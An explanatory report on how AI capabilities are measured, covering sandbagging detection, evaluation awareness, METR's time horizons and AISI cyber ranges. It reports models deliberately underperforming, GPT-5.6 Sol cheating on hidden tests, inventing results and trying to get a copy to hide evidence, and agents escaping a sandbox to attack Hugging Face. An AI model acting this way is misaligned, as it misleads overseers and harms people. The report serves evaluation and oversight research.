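The testers' verdict on a model counted as correct if they gave a sandbagger at least a 90% chance of sandbagging, or an honest model at most 50%. They got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, they were confident that only Cedar was fit for release. The rules rewarded extreme answers, so the testers' stated probabilities probably exaggerate how sure they were, but their ranking of the models was still badly wrong.

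### Why the testers failed

Reading the models' answers misled the evaluators. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned them from a model that really made such mistakes, while the honest models made plenty of strange ones. An automated assistant that helped read the transcripts even flagged Baobab's 49.9% on a science exam as suspicious, since a score so close to half might be deliberate.

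The testers also tried prompts that might persuade a model to do its best, along with irrelevant ones, such as Bible verses, that shouldn't have helped an honest model. Some of the irrelevant prompts raised honest models' scores anyway. Cedar, which was sandbagging, gained less from prompting than Yew, which was honest, so a test based on such gains would have flagged the wrong model.

Probes did somewhat better. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, in this case to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests. But they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the testers didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

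Supervised training on a single correct example of the task worked best. For each test they tried, the testers repeatedly trained the suspect model on one successful solution from a stronger model, then measured the change in its score on the whole test. Cedar's score rose sharply wherever it had been sandbagging. The testers ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

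Training on something other than the task being tested was less reliable. Training Cedar on examples from one test mostly restored its performance on the others, because it sandbagged on all of them. This approach wouldn't detect a model like Oak, which sandbags on only one kind of task. Training Cedar and Oak not to refuse recovered none of their hidden performance, because neither was refusing. OpenAI's removal of refusals from gpt-oss would not, by itself, have exposed a model that gave plausible wrong answers.

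Taylor and colleagues separate detecting sandbagging from removing it. A gain after training doesn't prove that a model was holding back, because honest models can improve too. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on the science exam, which kept the testers suspicious of it. But a developer that wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it on the task and use the higher score, without settling whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a precaution for now.

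Ten models and one team of testers are too few to estimate how often any method would succeed. Both sandbagging models in the harder game came from the same original model. The builders could train the sandbagging in directly, as a dishonest developer might, which may have made it harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident.

### Training with weak teachers

Taylor and colleagues' testers had correct solutions from a stronger model. Testers of the world's most capable model can't get solutions that way, and human experts may not be able to tell whether its answers are right. Ryd and colleagues studied this problem in 2026 with gpt-oss-120b, which they trained to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when a prompt told it to.

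The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* describes the experiment. The people trying to recover the ability could use only ten known correct answers and much weaker models as teachers, GPT-4o mini or the still weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming. The people who built the sandbagger knew the training methods in advance and could prepare it to resist them.

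| Training method | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on GPT-4o mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Supervised, on Llama 3.1 8B's answers | 40% in mathematics |
| Supervised, on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | little or none in most runs |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning failed in two ways. When a weak model graded the answers, the sandbagger learned to write convincing wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy stayed the same. When the reward came from the ten verified questions instead, the sandbagger gave almost no correct answers for training to reinforce.

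Supervised training first broke the model's habit of deliberately answering wrongly. Reinforcement learning could then reward the good answers that appeared. The combination worked even with Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher, because the teacher's answers only had to move the model away from deliberate failure, which didn't require being able to solve the hardest problems.

This result depends on the model being unable to tell training from later use. When Ryd and colleagues gave the sandbagging model clues about which was which, recovery with the weakest teacher fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. The model could answer correctly during training, leaving nothing to correct, and return to wrong answers afterwards.

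That is a serious problem for a developer that wants honest work from the model every day. It matters less for a dangerous-capability test with an answer key, because a model that answers correctly during training has shown that it can. The tester should therefore record the model's best score from any stage, including on new questions asked under training conditions. Without an answer key, the tester might not notice that the answers had improved.

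### Editing a model's activity

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so a higher score afterwards may come from something the model has just learned. Several methods from late 2026 leave the parameters alone and change the model's internal activity while it answers.

Le and colleagues' method, reference-grafting, starts from the difference between a model's average activity when it answers honestly and when it sandbags. That difference defines a direction, v, which has length one. If h is the model's activity at some layer, its position along this direction is h·v. The method replaces that position with t, the typical honest value, and leaves everything else as it was:

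h → h − (h·v)v + t·v.

In one small model, the position was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when the password unlocked it. As the researchers raised the position, accuracy stayed low until about +31, 61% of the way across, then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, 29% of the way across, recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy, while setting it to the unlocked value of +68 recovered nearly all of it. Le and colleagues think an earlier study's attempt to push a model's activity in a chosen direction failed because the push didn't move the model past the point where it unlocks.

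Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting closed 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and honest accuracy, about as much as fine-tuning did. (At 101%, a model did slightly better than it had with the password.) A direction calculated from school science questions also unlocked answers to WMDP questions, so a tester might not need hazardous material to find it. However, on another team's model built from Gemma 2, grafting closed only 44% of the gap.

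In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied where in the model such an edit has to be made. On their account, early layers record that the model should sandbag, and a later layer uses this record to determine the answer. An edit works if it comes after the last such record and before the answer. Editing a single layer worked in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery across those kinds of lock was 96%.

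This technique failed completely on models with circuit breaking, which scrambles the activity again at successive layers. Tan and colleagues instead unlocked those models by storing the internal traces that the password leaves in the model's memory of a prompt, then inserting them when the model read a question without the password.

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instead studied attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. They found that certain groups of heads work together less closely when a model sandbags. Switching off the heads that changed most recovered some of the hidden performance in four models, though the amount varied between models. On average, this recovered more than switching off randomly chosen heads, and it lowered accuracy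 by at most 1.25 points when the models answered honestly.

These edits can't teach a model a subject, because they leave its parameters unchanged and contain no answers to the test questions. If accuracy on new questions jumps from near chance to near the honest level, the model must already have had the knowledge.

Their weakness is that the tester must first observe the model both sandbagging and answering honestly. The researchers could do this because they had the password or could tell the model to be honest, but someone testing a model they suspect of sandbagging has no known password and can't be sure that an "honest" prompt works. Le and colleagues also found that a direction taken from one type of sandbagging doesn't undo another. The direction for models that follow an instruction to fail is almost unrelated to the one for models with a trained lock.

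### Models that notice the test

A model can't choose to underperform on tests unless it can tell when it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it is becoming more common in Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of one model that differ in their safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both versions voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

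A model may notice a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also looks at internal activity. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures in the Mythos 5.2 system card. In Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced at least one of its choices.

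| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

By this definition, the 43% excludes cases in which the model noticed the test but behaved as it would have anyway. But cheema finds Anthropic's wording confusing and its disclosure incomplete, and mainly objects that the company hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour.

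How much recognising a test changes a model's answers matters more than how often the model recognises one. Suppose a model recognised 43% of the questions in an exam as a test and did 10 points worse on those. Its overall score would fall by 4.3 points. If recognising the test didn't affect its answers, the score wouldn't change, and if it made the model try harder, the score would rise.

Anthropic's audits also examine how a model behaves, whereas a capability test measures what it can do. Results about behaviour are more doubtful. Help Net Security reports that in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine the model), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Better training may explain the drop, but a model that suspects a test might also leave the credentials alone and use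 them elsewhere.

Mythos 5.2's capability scores show no obvious sign of sandbagging. In an Anthropic test, it found 89.6% of 1,829 publicly known software flaws, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2 had the most evaluation awareness yet got the higher hacking score, so it can't have been hiding most of this ability. It could still have held back a little without the score showing it. Memory may also have helped, since the flaws were public.

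Evaluators could give a model a biology or hacking exam, then run it again while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. The difference in scores would estimate how many points evaluation awareness adds or removes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes experiments on inhibiting these signs.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. However, the report lists as limitations that such capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

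An advantage of supervised fine-tuning is that it doesn't depend on hiding the test from the model. A developer can make a test look more like ordinary work, but a more capable model will probably find other clues. Training on correct answers changes the model's behavior even when the model detects that it is being tested.

### Teaching the ability instead of finding it

The same training can also give a model an ability it didn't have. Oak's score on its hacking challenges rose about 35 points after training on one example but only 13 after entering its password, so the lock accounts for well under half of the gain. Some of the rest may be new skill, such as better use of the tools, and some may be existing ability that the password didn't bring out.

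Tic-tac-toe, another test in the auditing game, shows how misleading such a gain can be. After training on one successful game, most of the models, including honest ones, could win or draw almost every time. Their opponent always made the same moves in reply, so a model only had to repeat the sequence it had memorized, and its nearly perfect score was almost no evidence of skill.

Testers can limit this problem by using few training examples and scoring the model on different questions. A broad gain from very little training is hard to explain as learning, as when ten unrelated examples restored hundreds of WMDP answers. A trusted model of similar ability, trained in the same way, would show how much improvement to expect from a model that isn't hiding anything. In the auditing game, the testers had only the small Llama model for this comparison. It gained 10 points on one group of reasoning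 tasks, so a gain of that size was weak evidence that any other model was hiding ability.

How much it matters whether fine-tuning brings out existing skills or teaches new ones depends on who will have the model. An attacker can teach new skills to an open model such as gpt-oss, so a worst-case test should count whatever the attacker has the resources to teach. Wallace and colleagues deliberately taught new skills when they trained for hacking and for finding faults in protocols. They report that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so their training there brought out or assisted existing knowledge more than it added to it.

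If users can't retrain a model, a score that includes skills taught during testing may overstate what they could do with it. A developer may accept that error near a threshold, because underestimating the model would be worse. But a developer could also dismiss an alarming score by claiming that the testers taught the model the skill. That claim would be easier to check if testers reported separate scores before training, after removing refusals, and after training on the task.

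### Tasks without an answer key

All of these experiments used tasks with clear right answers, and most of the tasks were short. The most worrying abilities often involve tasks unlike these. For example, nobody has a set of correct solutions for the weapons work that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers, and nobody should write one.

As a substitute, OpenAI trained and tested the model mostly on harmless tasks that resemble the difficult steps. For example, to train it to find faults in protocols, OpenAI had another model insert mistakes into existing protocols, so the right answers were already known. This works for individual steps, but it doesn't show whether a model could choose a sound overall plan. Anthropic's experts found Mythos Preview weak at choosing such plans.

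A model that works for days on a research project has many more ways to underperform than one that answers exam questions. It could read the wrong data file or make a logical error that is hard to find, and an honest model might do the same by accident. A grader that sees only the finished report couldn't easily tell deliberate errors from accidental ones. Combining weak examples with reinforcement learning, as in Ryd and colleagues' study, may help, but a grader still has to recognise better work.

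### Built-in and natural sandbagging

Researchers also created every sandbagging model in these studies by instructing or training it to fail. Such behaviour may be more superficial than sandbagging that develops in ordinary training, and so easier to remove. Taylor and colleagues warn that their success with a single example may not carry over to a model that sandbags because of its own goals.

Some of the artificial models resemble the natural kind more closely than others. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to build models that need no password and fail whenever the text suggests an evaluation. They varied the wording so that the models had to recognise the situation rather than a particular phrase. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the lost performance. But the methods that unlocked models with simpler locks failed on circuit-broken models.

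Natural sandbagging could also be easier to catch. A model that has to work out when to underperform might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, whereas Taylor and colleagues' models had no need to reason about it. But a model that understands what the testers are doing could adapt to them, which a fixed lock can't do.

If a model still scores low on a short task with known answers after supervised training on correct examples, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability. A developer would find it hard to fake that result if someone else ran the training. A low score after the same training is much weaker evidence that a model couldn't carry out a long project that no one can reliably grade.

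## Agent tasks scored by a program: METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

A program can grade some long projects. For example, repaired software either passes its tests or fails them, however long the repair took. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has assembled such tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, partly to judge how close models are to automating AI research. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on them, and Sol cheated so often that the result could have been 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

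### Measuring ability in hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of tasks the model can complete, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

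To get the human times, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. METR usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If two people take 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours. The professionals don't know the project beforehand, so a 2-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who knows the software well.

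METR then fits a curve to the model's results. If t is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t)),

where a and b are the values that best fit the data. The horizon is the t at which p is one half, which is 2^(a/b).

METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. The odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 as task length doubles about 2.4 times, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.57. On the same curve, the model would complete about 29% of 8-hour tasks.

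A model that succeeds half the time overall may still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

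The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post whose code was mostly written by AI, found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is much less sensitive, with doubling times changing by less than 10% in every variation. A threshold stated in hours would therefore depend on the horizon lengths, which are less reliable than the growth rate.

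### From an attempt to a pass

METR runs the model in a harness, which it also calls a scaffold. It runs each task six times, and each run lasts until the model submits its work or runs out of time or tokens. A program then checks the submission, for instance by running tests that the model hasn't seen.

The scoring program checks only what the model submits, not how the model produced it. If hidden tests check for certain outputs, a model can pass by writing working software or by finding out the expected outputs and supplying them. The second method may be far easier, and training that rewards passing similar checks can teach a model to use it.

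For these tasks, METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Its software and staff flag suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR normally scores confirmed cheating as failure. The official score therefore depends on both the scoring program and human judgement about whether the runs it accepted involved cheating.

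With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this second step made a modest difference. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27, and people confirmed 14 of those as cheating. Scoring the 14 as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR would have reached the same conclusion about the model's danger either way.

### Three results for one model

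Seven months later, METR found more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. Among other things, Sol obtained information about hidden tests and got hold of an answer that the task was supposed to conceal. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
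| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure, nearly seven working weeks according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, is about 24 times the lowest. The lowest is roughly the same as the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026.

A hypothetical example shows how the gap can get so large. Suppose a model attempts ten 12-hour tasks. Without cheating, it passes five and fails one, and it cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 50% if the tester counts the four cheating runs as failures, 83% if the tester drops them, and 90% if the tester counts them as successes. On a curve with the same slope as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, those rates correspond to horizons of 12, 85 and about 174 hours. The curve is so flat that a moderate change in the success rate produces a large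 change in hours.

Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have done any of the tasks it cheated on honestly, while counting it as success assumes that Sol could have done all of them. Neither assumption is likely to be quite right, since a model may cheat because it can't do a task or because cheating is quicker.

### Why leaving out the cheating doesn't work

Dropping the suspect runs removes the data that METR most needs to estimate Sol's time horizon. Under the fitted curve, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so an attempt is most informative when success and failure are equally likely. If Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours and its curve is as steep as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, Sol passes a 20-minute task about 95% of the time. About five attempts at such a task would then provide as much information as one attempt at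 an 11-hour task.

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's current set, Time Horizon 1.1, would take a person 8 hours or more. METR says it has measured human times for just five of those 31, and the other times are estimates. After METR dropped Sol's cheating runs, several informative long tasks had no data left. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

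Dropping runs probably also biases the result upwards. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the dropped runs are the ones it was most likely to fail.

The figure of 270 hours is also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers measurements with these tasks unreliable. In November 2025, METR estimated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result of any model on every task in an older, smaller set. The estimate was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that seemed faulty. If a model passes nearly all the tasks, METR can't use them to determine whether its horizon is 30 hours or 300.

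### What METR concluded

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's ability. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR based these conclusions on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

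Both kinds of evidence are weaker than a successful test by METR would have been. The scores came from the developer, and the same tendency to cheat could have affected them if a program scored the tasks. The trend shows what to expect from a typical new model, so it gives little warning of an unusual one. METR's own test contributed little to its conclusion, but the conclusion may well be right, since the Critical level is very high and a tester can see that a model falls short of it without knowing the model's exact horizon.

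The choice of scoring rule could matter more for a model closer to a dangerous level of capability. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR argued that a horizon of up to 20 hours was still too short for catastrophic risk from automated AI research or from models spreading on their own. Sol's 11.3 hours is within that limit, but the upper end of its interval and the figures of 71 and 270 hours are above it. METR's earlier argument doesn't apply to a model that exceeds 20 hours, though exceeding the limit doesn't by itself make a model dangerous.

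METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI can detect and report cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR could become more worried if future models showed far less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. An outsider couldn't tell from a fall in detected cheating alone whether models were behaving better or concealing more.

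### Getting a low score

Cheating can make Sol look more capable than it is, but METR's usual remedy, which is to count cheating as failure, can have the opposite effect. A model that takes a shortcut fails the task even if it could have solved it honestly, so a very capable model that visibly cheats often enough could receive a low official score. Even if nobody intended this, a developer whose model is near a threshold would benefit from not having trained it to stop cheating.

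Changing the scaffold is another easy way to lower a score. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's own software for programming agents, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes on METR's usual scaffold. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, so the comparison is rough. Still, a developer could truthfully report only the lower figure, as with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

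METR protects against this by adjusting the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks before the main test. It also gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found that going beyond 5 million helped only modestly.

Even good-faith changes to the tasks can alter the result. When METR introduced its current set of tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

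### When agents went after the scorer

Sol also cheats outside METR's tests. OpenAI estimated how Sol would behave in ordinary use by having it take over requests that people had made to an earlier model. In about 0.25% of coding tasks from OpenAI employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Two of OpenAI's examples, according to Transformer, are uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and inventing research results. A rate of one task in 400 is low, but an employee might give an agent that many tasks in a few months.

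In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but they got out of their environment and found an unauthorised way to communicate. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that the attack lasted several days and that hundreds of agents eventually joined it.

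METR investigated with Redwood Research and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage of it, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI had developed the agents and organised the test that set off the attack, but it did not find until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably been responsible.

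This case complicates METR's rule that cheating counts as failure. The rule makes sense for a research test, because finding out how the scorer works is no evidence that a model can do research. But breaking out of the environment and into a company is the very ability a hacking test is meant to detect. A program that recorded only whether the agents completed their assigned task would have missed the most alarming result. For hacking tests, at least, the tester should record a successful break-out as evidence of capability, whatever the task's score.

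### One line in the prompt

METR thinks that measured cheating rates depend on the scaffold's prompts and the task's exact wording, as well as on the model. In a November 2026 comparison of two Anthropic models, adding one line to tell them that their environment was a benchmark lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same change lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

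The newer model cheats less often than the older one, by about 40% without the line and about 87% with it. Both figures are accurate, and a developer could report whichever suited it. A cheating rate therefore means little unless the tester also publishes the wording.

It's unclear why the line worked. Fable 5.2 may behave better when it knows someone is testing it, in which case the 7% would understate its cheating in ordinary work. Or the line may have made the task clearer. Someone who asks an agent for a working program may not care how it gets there, but the word "benchmark" implies that only an honest attempt is useful. If so, Fable 5.2 is just better at following an implied rule. Running the same tasks with an explicit ban on shortcuts but no mention of a benchmark would help separate the two explanations.

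In either case, the line can change a capability score. Suppose a model cheats on 34% of its attempts and the tester counts those as failures. If the line reduces cheating to 7%, then 27% of all attempts become honest, and some of those will pass. The success rate could rise by up to 27 percentage points without the model becoming more capable. Adding the line is probably right for a capability test, which needs honest attempts, but it could make an estimate of how often the model cheats at work badly misleading.

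### Keeping the model away from the answers

The most direct remedy is to seal the environment so that the model cannot access the answers or the scorer. METR did some of this in January, when it removed 15 tasks and updated 53. Some of these tasks were easy to cheat on, and others had confusing instructions or faulty scoring. Five months later, Sol cheated more than any earlier public model, so the revision had not removed every way to cheat.

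Designers can close only the gaps they know about, and an agent that is better at hacking will find more. Sealing is still worth the effort because it makes cheating harder without affecting honest work. It works best if the scorer runs on a separate machine after the agent has finished. However, the agent then gets less feedback during the task, which makes the test less like ordinary programming, where people run their tests constantly.

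If a model finds a gap, the tester can close it and run the task again. The rerun tests whether the model can do the task honestly, which none of the three scoring rules does. This takes time, and the model may find another gap, but it looks like the best use of a tester's effort for the few long tasks that determine the horizon.

### Reading what the model did

Reading transcripts catches cheating that got past the environment. The monitor that METR used on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max caught 95% of known examples from other models, but almost half of the runs it flagged contained no cheating. Without human review, METR would have marked 27 runs as failed instead of 14. The 95% figure covers only kinds of cheating that METR had already seen, and the monitor might miss new kinds more often.

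A full evaluation takes about 1,000 runs. At the rate from November 2025, roughly 70 of those would need human review, and a model like Sol would produce more that do. METR says the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. Business Standard reports that Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told Business Insider the organisation had struggled to hire enough researchers.

METR had access to Sol's reasoning, the text the model writes for itself while working, which makes the review easier because it can show whether the model took a shortcut knowingly. Reasoning is less reliable for finding sandbagging. The same kind of monitor caught 79% of artificial examples. It flagged seven of 51 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all false alarms, and METR found no sandbagging in another 30 that people read. At the 79% detection rate, the monitor would have had about a one-in-five chance of missing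 a real case among the 51.

This evidence is useful only while models write down what they are doing. OpenAI told METR that it does not train its models against their written reasoning, which METR counts among OpenAI's good practices. Such training would teach models to conceal their intentions when they write out their reasoning. METR also notes that OpenAI reported cases in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Apollo Research, which also tested Sol, found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have noticed tests less often or written less down.

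Reviewers need to check failures as well as passes. METR looked through many of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failed runs and found seven tasks that seemed broken or ambiguous. Excluding them raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that checking only failures is very biased, because every correction favours the model. Checking only suspicious passes has the opposite bias. Checking a random sample of both would avoid this, but reviewers would have to read many dull transcripts.

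Reporting the score under several rules takes almost no extra work, because the runs already exist. METR's three figures made the weakness of the measurement obvious. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, Sol would have looked like an ordinary model with an ordinary margin of error. But publishing several figures doesn't settle which one a decision should use, and a developer with a choice will prefer the lowest. The developer should therefore state in its policy, before the test, what happens if the figures fall on different sides of a threshold. The cautious answer is to treat the model as having crossed the threshold until a better test shows otherwise.

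### Longer tasks and human graders

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities, in the second half of its title, as "getting harder to measure". The new task set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

Models did much worse where people had to judge the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

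METR had seen a similar gap before, when models performed substantially worse after it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on a program. A human grader notices faults that the program's author never thought to test for, and the model has no hidden test suite to find. Human graders may also disagree or be misled by a confident explanation, and they can't mark a thousand runs in a day. But their marks are more relevant than a program's to a claim that a model could automate research, because much of research is deciding what is worth doing, which no program checks.

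Models have kept improving on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the models would reach tasks that take a working month, or 160 hours, in a little over seven months. Timing three skilled people on each of 30 tasks of that length would take 14,400 hours, or about seven years for one person working full time.

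## Complete simulated network attacks: the UK institute's cyber range

An attack on a company's computer network is another long task that a program can score, since the attacker either gains control of the network or doesn't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models carry out such attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build. One range, The Last Ones, imitates the weakly defended network of a small company. The attack takes 32 linked steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help.

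### What a finished attack shows

AISI also sets models separate puzzles that each test a particular hacking skill. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. In a complete attack, a model also has to decide what to try next, keep track of what it has found and recover from mistakes. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, describes models that do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or correct their own errors. A high puzzle score can therefore overstate what a model could do in a real attack.

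Guessing won't get a model through a long chain of steps. If a model completes each step with probability q and one failure ends the run, it finishes all 32 steps with probability q³². With q at one half, that happens about once in 4 billion runs. The model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its runs, and at 98.4% to finish 60%. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures don't measure their skill.

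Memorized knowledge helps a model more than guessing does, but it isn't enough. Even a model that has read about every technique it needs must still apply them to this network, where later steps depend on access gained in earlier ones. A leaked solution would be a bigger problem, because the route through The Last Ones is planted and stays the same. A model that had seen it could skip the search and just carry out the steps.

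Lowering the score is much easier. A sandbagging model has to miss many questions to do badly on an exam, but it only has to get stuck once in a chain of steps. When an honest model gets stuck, evaluators also learn nothing about its ability at the later steps. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, ends in an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

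### Three runs in ten

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of that model and for GPT-5.5. The last column below gives exact 95% confidence intervals for the true success rate, calculated from the number of finished runs.

| Model | Average steps completed | Runs finished | 95% interval |
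|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not given | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Ten runs are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview is better. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes would split six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version's 3 completions in 10 attempts at Cooling Tower are better evidence.

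Most of the April version's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from its three finished runs. Those runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 completed steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16.

Whether a model can finish at all matters more for judging danger than whether it finishes 30% or 60% of the time, because an attacker on an undefended network can try again. At 30% per run, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 66%. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, ten attempts give about a 50% chance. But a handful of failed runs is weak evidence that a model can't finish. A model with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, and AISI ran several older models only five times at the full computing budget.

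### A harder range, solved on first use

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved it.

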